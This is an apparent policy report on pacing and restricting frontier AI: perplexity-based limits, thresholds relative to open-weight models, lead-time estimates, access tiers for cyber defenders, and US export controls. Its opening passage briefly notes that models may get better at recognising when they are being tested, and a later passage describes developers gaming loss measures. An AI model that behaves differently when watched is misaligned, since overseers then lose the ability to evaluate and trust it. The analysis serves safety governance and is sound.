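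In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using this figure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

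Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed on 30 November with an essay calling for shared limits that developers could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside body to check compliance.

The limit might be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the faster fall comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss.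 He doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number through choices about training and test format. And a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

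Figures from Kaplan's post, presented in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), strongly support the first objection. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when pretraining hardly improved, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from other sources.

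Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold, especially once a cap left other methods as the only way to make progress.

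Comparing companies is harder still. Each one tests on its own code, so oaoage says outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that distortion.

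In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could build a common test set fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A developer could make a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under a cap, and that progress could jump if those methods leaked or a company broke the agreement. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits.

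OpenAI designed its measure to control how fast companies build models, not who may buy them, so a government shouldn't use it to assign tiers. It does have one advantage over capability tests, which is that a developer knows the loss before finishing the model. A sudden drop would give officials some warning that a new class of model is coming. They would have to get the figure from the developer, since outsiders normally can't compute it for a closed model.

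### Thresholds that move with open-weight models

Current AI is what governments can get anywhere, so a relative threshold exempts any model that is no better than the best open-weight model. Officials give a closed model and the best open-weight model the same test, and restrict the closed one only if it scores higher by more than the margin of error. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, since withdrawn, contained such an exemption.

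Some comparisons use a fixed baseline instead. METR quotes OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk, which is meaningful help to a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that crosses that threshold stays above it even if free models later offer the same help. A fixed baseline suits a developer deciding whether its product needs safeguards, since the danger to the public doesn't disappear when somebody else creates it too. The moving baseline is right for an export authority, which wants to know what a restriction would achieve.

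An exempt model can therefore still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A relative threshold would exempt closed models with the same skill from export restrictions. Firefox users would be in just as much danger, and a government could still require safeguards and monitoring at home.

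Officials should test an open model after a serious attempt to restore what its developer removed, and do so separately for each capability. Moonshot AI, for example, reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code before releasing the weights, but someone who has the weights may be able to train that ability back in. If officials test only the released version, they may set the baseline too low and restrict closed models that offer a determined adversary nothing new.

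Under this system, a foreign company can end another country's controls by publishing an open model. That is uncomfortable, but the model's release would make the controls largely useless even if they stayed in law. Before lifting them, a government could sensibly wait for a second laboratory to confirm the comparison, and check that the rival could run the open model at a useful scale as well as download it.

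The methods work best in sequence. With a compute threshold, developers know early that they must report a model. Tests then determine whether any of the model's capabilities belongs in a restricted tier, and a comparison with open-weight models shows when export restrictions on that capability are no longer useful. How soon that happens depends on how long the developers of closed models stay ahead.

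### How long a lead lasts

In late 2026, open models were about three months behind closed ones in general ability. Raschka measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. It was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so the date of an estimate can matter as much as the method. The lag at release has not fallen steadily towards zero either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, seven days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

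The lead is longer in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate, which is based on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing models' attacks on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, which implies a gap of roughly five months. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI judges that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become more skilled.

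Estimates for whole models vary as well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, released in April, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to ORF Middle East. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap for Chinese open models at four months. The models, tests and dates all differ, so a careful official would plan for a range rather than rely on one estimate.

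A company's lead over its competitors can be far shorter than its country's lead over open-weight models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, so Anthropic was only briefly the sole company with an AI that could complete AISI's simulated attack. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the US government had authority over every known supplier of that capability for much longer. A government should count from the day a capability becomes available from a source it cannot restrict, which will often be an open-weight model but could also be a closed model from a rival state.

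### What a 30-day review costs

A government may want time to examine a restricted model before its release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a US arrangement under which participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. If the review does not change when an open-weight equivalent arrives, it shortens the developer's lead.

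| Estimate of the lead | Lead without a review | Lead left after 30 days | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at its weights release | 64 days | 34 days (1.1 months) | 47% |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 63 days (2.1 months) | 32% |
| General ability, best American open model on 3 December | 177 days | 147 days (4.8 months) | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 (CAISI) | about 8 months | about 7 months | 12% |
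| Cyber (AISI, July) | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 14–25% |
| Cyber (Epoch AI, October) | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 14–16% |

These results are somewhat pessimistic. Rival developers learn from a model once it is on sale, for instance by training their own models on its answers, so a later release may slow them too. If it does, the review shortens the lead by less than 30 days.

A month's delay for government review would also affect some developers more than others. The developer of a general-purpose model could lose a third or even half of the time before a free equivalent appears. For a cyber model, the loss would be about a sixth on Epoch AI's figures, and network defenders would still have five or six months to find and repair flaws before an equivalent became free to download. The government would lose nothing during the review, since it would have the model. The delay is therefore much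 easier to justify for a model with exceptional hacking skills than for one that is only the best at office work.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All these estimates begin with the release of a closed model, and developers have their models for some time before that. OpenAI's own perplexity figures include an internal model that is, as Mowshowitz notes, a further step beyond GPT-6.2. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations, and Raschka's method ignores any model that the public cannot use. The true gap, from the day one developer has a capability to the day the other has it, is therefore

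true gap = measured lag when the open weights came out + time the closed developer held its model − time the open developer held its own

Open-weight developers also hold models back, but sometimes only briefly. Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November, though it must have had the model privately for a while before sales began. The measured lag was 64 days when the weights came out. If Moonshot had held the model for 20 days in all, and the closed developer had held the matching one for 60, the true gap would be 64 + 60 − 20 = 104 days. Both holding times are invented, and outsiders seldom learn the real figures. The true gap exceeds the measured one whenever closed developers hold models longer than open ones do, and safety testing, restricted releases and government reviews all delay closed developers.

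A government can easily misread its own effect on the measured lag between closed and open models. If a 30-day review delays a closed model and the open equivalent still arrives on schedule, the measured lag shrinks by 30 days while the true gap stays the same. An official who looked only at the public figures would conclude that rivals were catching up, and might relax security around the laboratories just when they held more unreleased work worth stealing. Rules on protecting weights should therefore apply from the day a model exists. A state without frontier developers can measure the public gap, but it needs a producer state or a company to tell it how much further ahead the unreleased models are.

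## Deciding who may use a restricted model

Once a model is judged sensitive enough to restrict, somebody has to decide who may still use it. Refusing everyone would leave defenders worse off. People who repair software need much the same skills as people who attack it, and attackers can eventually get those skills from an open-weight model, a stolen one or one they train themselves. Developers and governments therefore give some users access before others. Nearly all their experience so far is with models that are good at hacking.

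### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the fullest account of how to decide who may use a restricted model. It applies differential access to cyber security, so that defenders benefit more from AI than attackers do, and offers developers three approaches.

A developer that *promotes access* opens a model to everyone, perhaps by publishing the weights, and offers defenders early access or financial help to encourage them to adopt it. A developer that *manages access* gives vetted defenders abilities it withholds from the public. A developer that *denies by default* admits only a select few. IAPS reserves denial for extreme cases, such as a model that would let a small criminal group attack as capably as a state.

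The decision starts with how skilled the model is. IAPS suggests rating this on the scale AISI uses, where 0 means no skill, 3 matches a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 6 matches a well-resourced state. The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a developer should treat a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as a 5. The developer should also allow for customers making the model more capable by adding tools or training it further.

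Next, the developer sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can help reach it. It judges each candidate on how much damage a successful attack on them would do, how well they could use the model, and how well they could prevent others from gaining access to it. The developer chooses an approach and the controls to go with it only after assessing the candidates.

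IAPS leans towards promoting even a high-scoring model, rather than restricting it, if open-weight models are already as good. A relative threshold exempts such models from export restrictions for the same reason.

Suppose a developer wants to protect hospitals and has an expert-level model that no open model matches. The applicants below are invented, but the decisions follow the sample tiers in the IAPS report.

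| Applicant | Damage if attacked | Ability to guard access | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a widely used operating system | Very high | High | Full access with few safeguards |
| Small security firm that monitors 200 hospitals | High | Medium | Reduced safeguards: may prove that a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a named target |
| Independent researcher with a record of reporting flaws | Low | Medium | The same reduced safeguards |
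| Regional hospital with one security employee | High | Low | Ordinary public access, plus protection through the security firm |

Hospitals are a difficult case because they have a great deal to lose but could neither make much use of the model nor protect their accounts from theft. The best way to help a hospital is to give access to a firm that already serves it, which is why IAPS gives priority to software suppliers and security providers when places are limited. This works only for hospitals that can afford such a firm.

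All three approaches give defenders some benefit, because denying them a capability doesn't keep it from attackers for long. IAPS warns of an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states or thieves have a capability that most defenders have never been able to test against their own systems. Even under denial by default, a government that kept a powerful model to itself could help other organisations without giving them access, by running simulated attacks on their networks, with their agreement, and telling them what it found.

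Outside evaluators, as well as defenders, have a good claim to early access. RUSI points out that evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find ways the safeguards can be bypassed. An evaluator may not protect any network, so a procedure that scores applicants only as defenders would wrongly reject one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would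 pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The plan closely resembled one that IAPS had published a year earlier. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that the institute had proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders" and listed Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as example members. All three became Glasswing partners.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many were in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic,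 and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sound test of importance, but Anthropic set it, and applicants couldn't easily tell how to pass it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. Anthropic was still working on a formal programme to decide who would get the next model, Mythos 5. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, so it reached at most one in a thousand of them.

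Anthropic widened access through a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for security teams the company has approved. The programme covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models until August, when Anthropic announced an expansion in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October the company relaunched it with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic no longer reserves its best cyber model for a hand-picked group.

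### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI admitted far more people from the start and varied what they could do. It announced Trusted Access for Cyber before Anthropic launched Glasswing, and CyberScoop reports that the programme grew to thousands of individuals and organisations. Applicants must prove who they are and use the models for defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test, but they don't have to run critical infrastructure.

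In May 2026 the programme had three levels, which OpenAI illustrated in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a flaw that was already public. The version for approved defenders wrote one for a test environment but refused to try it on a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, did both. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary model.

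OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak, with two tiers above public access. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for specialists who develop attacks to test defences. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the gap between the tiers by the share of advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks or getting past a login, that each version carried out in the company's own test.

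| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, earlier model | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue scores barely higher than public access because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. It removes the separate filters that screen users' requests, which helps with everyday work such as investigating a break-in, but the model itself is still trained to refuse some requests. Red supplies a model with different training, so for the most dangerous tasks the important decision is who gets Red.

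Members of both tiers accept monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. Since 1 September, individuals have also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. Members may not build Daybreak into products for their own customers, but approved security vendors can do so through a partner programme. OpenAI describes two routes on its *Daybreak Defense Network* page: a vendor can put selected results from the model into a product, or its trained staff can operate the model and give the customer the outcome. Either would suit the regional hospital in the example above. OpenAI features 16 security companies on the page, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Sophos, and warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

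OpenAI still held some capability back from everyone. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber risk, one step below "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, a few days before the August expansion because Astra's hacking abilities had reached the critical level in testing.

### Few users or many

At first, Anthropic gave a small group access to a model that the public couldn't use, while OpenAI gave a large group versions of its models with fewer restrictions, and most of those models were already public. By October the two companies' approaches were much more similar, with both using applications, tiers and safeguards that depend on the user.

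A small programme is easier to protect. Suppose that each member has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of letting an attacker into its account, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one break-in is then

1 − 0.995ⁿ

where *n* is the number of members. It comes to 22 per cent for 50 members, 63 per cent for 200 and practically 100 per cent for 3,000. The 0.5 per cent is invented, but any realistic figure leads to the same conclusion. A developer with thousands of members should expect to lose control of some accounts, so it needs to notice misuse quickly and cut the account off. Careful vetting can't do that job alone.

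A small programme also protects fewer people, and access to a model helps only if the flaws it finds are fixed. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt criticise both companies for concentrating on finding flaws when hospitals and utilities struggle to fix the ones they already know about. These organisations run their systems all day and can't install every patch. Cost is another obstacle, since Mythos is roughly 25 times as expensive to run as smaller models. Anthropic agrees that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck, so its count of 10,000 discovered flaws is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

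Ee and Kraprayoon compare managed access to a quarantine, which is useful only if somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They want governments to pick the defenders who need help first, pay for tools that work in a hospital or a water plant, and send engineers to install them. Based on the lags measured in 2026, defenders have roughly half a year before open-weight models give attackers similar cyber skills. If lobbying over access takes two months, defenders lose about a third of that time.

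### Executive Order 14409

The US government entered the process on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its expansion. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a four-part system.

The process begins with a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills. After consulting other officials, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of skill makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

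An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The final limit is shorter, but it covers only the time before partners get the model. The order does not limit how long the public then has to wait. It also does not define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one or give rejected applicants a way to appeal. It does direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defenders are the hardest to reach through the companies' own programmes.

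Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) notes, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review period and the list of partners could become requirements in practice. The order also preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including export controls. The government used export controls later in June to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers had reason to worry about the consequences of declining to cooperate.

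### How the arrangement worked in practice

Washington had begun to influence the choice of users before the order existed. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the opposition to national security and to doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The second reason is unusual for an access decision because it put the government in competition with other users for the same computing power.

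The clearest case is GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release the new models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The risk-analysis firm RANE reports in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the company acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called this the best way to reach wider access, but said it should not become the "long-term default". The government was vetting users before it had settled the rules for doing so, as officials still had more than a month to finish the voluntary framework.

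In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. Quartz (2026), also drawing on CNBC's reporting, adds that a new programme called Gold Eagle would give a central government body authority over the partners in each launch. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

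The report and the denial are partly compatible, because the official denied approving *releases*, while CNBC's sources described approval of *recipients*. The order also provides for a joint choice of partners. OpenAI's statement confirms that the government vetted the first users of GPT-5.6. It is less certain that the government could veto a partner a developer insisted on, since that claim rests on anonymous sources.

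The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. The next day its staff briefed technology companies on the contents, which the White House didn't plan to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that weren't invited didn't learn what the framework required. It was also unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether any foreign government could qualify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption for cheaper open models, but price is a weak guide to what a model can do.

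In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Developers of open models complained that they were particularly disadvantaged because the White House had largely left them out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

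President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, and on 4 October he announced a new AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Conner, writing after both, still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

Anthropic and OpenAI meanwhile kept taking applications under their own rules. Both enlarged their programmes after the White House finished the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether officials approved the new tiers, whether the models in them count as covered, or whether the government left these decisions to the companies.

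### A test of fairness

Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, has published useful criteria for judging such arrangements. They are modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a software flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish. That practice succeeded because everyone knew the procedure, even though the flaws stayed secret for a while. The criteria are meant to make the procedure for early access to AI equally well known, and they consist of five questions to ask of any system. Employees of Comcast, a communications company that would probably qualify under the criteria, wrote them, but the questions are fair to other applicants too.

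| Question | US government framework | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | No public criteria | At first, makers of software whose failure could be catastrophic; now security teams that qualify | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work |
| What must users do? | Not public | Meet security requirements and share lessons where they can | Prove identity, secure accounts and keep to approved uses |
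| How does access widen? | Government first, then partners; no public timetable after that | From about 50 members to about 200, then three tiers | From public access to Blue, then Red |
| Who coordinates? | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber security agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | Officials, with rules that are not public | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The government is strongest at coordination. Aspen Digital worries that no single company knows what software every industry uses, so whole sectors may go unprotected. Glasswing's first group supports this concern, since Anthropic had to add water and power companies two months later. Federal agencies have a wider view across industries and intelligence about which targets hostile states are pursuing. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

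The government does worse on eligibility and rules than the companies it is meant to guide. Aspen Digital is also concerned that private decisions distort markets, because a security vendor with early access can offer its customers something that its competitors can't. Moving the choice to Washington leaves that advantage in place and only changes whom the vendors have to lobby. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", and found that outsiders didn't understand how the programme worked.

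Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published benchmark would be easy to game and thieves could use a full list of partners to choose targets. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners, so a government could keep the benchmark classified and still publish who may apply, what security it expects, how long a decision takes and what would end a user's access. It could also tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, so that a utility that failed on account security would know what to fix. Letting applicants appeal to an official who didn't make the original decision would give a company that suspected political favouritism a way to challenge it.

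## Restricting transfer abroad through export controls

Export controls go further than a developer vetting its users, because they can bar whole countries or nationalities unless the government grants a licence. Customs officers can enforce these controls on chip shipments, but they have nothing to inspect when an engineer abroad rents those chips remotely or queries a model.

### What counts as an export

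American law is the most useful to study here because the US government has tried to control chips, weights and both kinds of remote use, and has changed its policy on most of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. Its position on each layer in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Layer | What leaves the country | American position |
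|---|---|---|
| Chips | A physical product | Licence for China and other arms-embargoed countries, for companies with a parent there, and for some other destinations |
| Weights | A copy of a file | No entry for AI weights on the control list |
| Remote use of chips | Computing time; the chips stay where they are | Licence for chips in a data centre that provides more than a set amount to Chinese companies |
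| Remote use of a model | Answers only | Traditionally not an export, but the government barred it for two models in June 2026 |

Chips are the easiest to define. BIS rates them by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The strictest category for data-centre chips starts at 4,800. Licence requirements depend on the buyer's ownership as well as the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it is outside China.

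A licence requirement can be close to a ban or close to a formality, depending on how officials review applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still had to apply for licences.

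Model weights are harder to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it and send it anywhere in seconds. A licence rule can stop a law-abiding company from storing a model in a foreign data centre, but it doesn't prevent theft, so it can only supplement good security.

For years BIS treated remote use as outside its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, so a company barred from buying a chip could still legally rent one. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server. Foreigners could use it from abroad as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology, conditions that a chatbot closely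 fits.

### Deemed exports

The US "deemed export" rule treats revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an employer needs the same licence to let an Indian engineer on a work visa in California open a controlled chip design as it would to email the design to India. The rule normally exempts US permanent residents.

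This makes sense for knowledge, since an engineer who has studied a design can take that knowledge home. It also makes sense for an AI developer's own staff, some of whom may be able to copy weights or read the training code. It makes much less sense for ordinary customers, since someone who asks a model to check a spreadsheet gets the answer but not the weights or source code.

Lawyers nevertheless advise companies to prepare for the wider reading. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the duty can extend to foreign employees and contractors who use a controlled model directly or indirectly. Indirect use is harder to manage because a sales platform or coding tool may send its users' requests to a model automatically, and may switch to the newest version without notice. To comply, a company would have to know which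 of its systems call the model and the nationality of everyone behind each request.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was the most ambitious attempt to control several layers at once, but it never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The framework required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country, with exceptions that divided the world into three groups.

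| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Companies based there needed no licence if they certified that they would follow the rules |
| Everyone else | Most countries, including India, Poland and Singapore | Small orders without a licence; larger ones within a national limit; more for approved data centres |
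| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others, plus Macau | The existing strict rules |

The limits for the middle group were set in TPP and are given here as the equivalent number of H200s. A single customer could get about 1,700 a year without a licence. Each country could accumulate about 50,000 from 2025 to 2027 through ordinary licences, or up to twice that if its government gave security assurances. A company that passed detailed vetting had a separate limit in each country, which rose from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these company limits so that the largest permitted cluster would be about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

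Companies from the low-risk group could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere, but they could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside the group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The control on weights was much narrower. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used in its own law. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one. This second exemption probably made little difference at first. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so few closed models above that threshold were likely to be worse than the best open one. The exemption would have mattered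 more as open models improved.

BIS deliberately did not restrict remote use of models. It argued that controlling the location of weights and large clusters would let people around the world keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs. This was sensible, because a customer in Warsaw could use an American model while the weights stayed somewhere the government trusted.

The treatment of chips was less precise. BIS had reason to act, because Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. But it limited exports to more than a hundred countries, most of which had done nothing wrong. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the low-risk group, so the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced limits that their neighbours did not. Data-centre companies could avoid the limits by moving their projects across an open border, and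 the governments of the restricted countries had good reason to feel slighted.

Industry and several partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Officials would not enforce the rule while they worked on a replacement.

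The Diffusion Rule had given companies four months' notice and a chance to comment, but its withdrawal was much less orderly. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and some of it restated older requirements the government still wanted. One result, described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), was that exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, a requirement dating from November 2023. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after it stopped enforcing the rule, BIS confirmed that they did. When a government drops a control, it should say on the same day which older rules still apply.

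### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export control powers against a particular frontier model.

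The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and misuse the model.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address, a payment card and an internet address may suggest where a customer lives, but none proves citizenship. The order also applied to foreigners living in America, so blocking foreign connections would not have been enough. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

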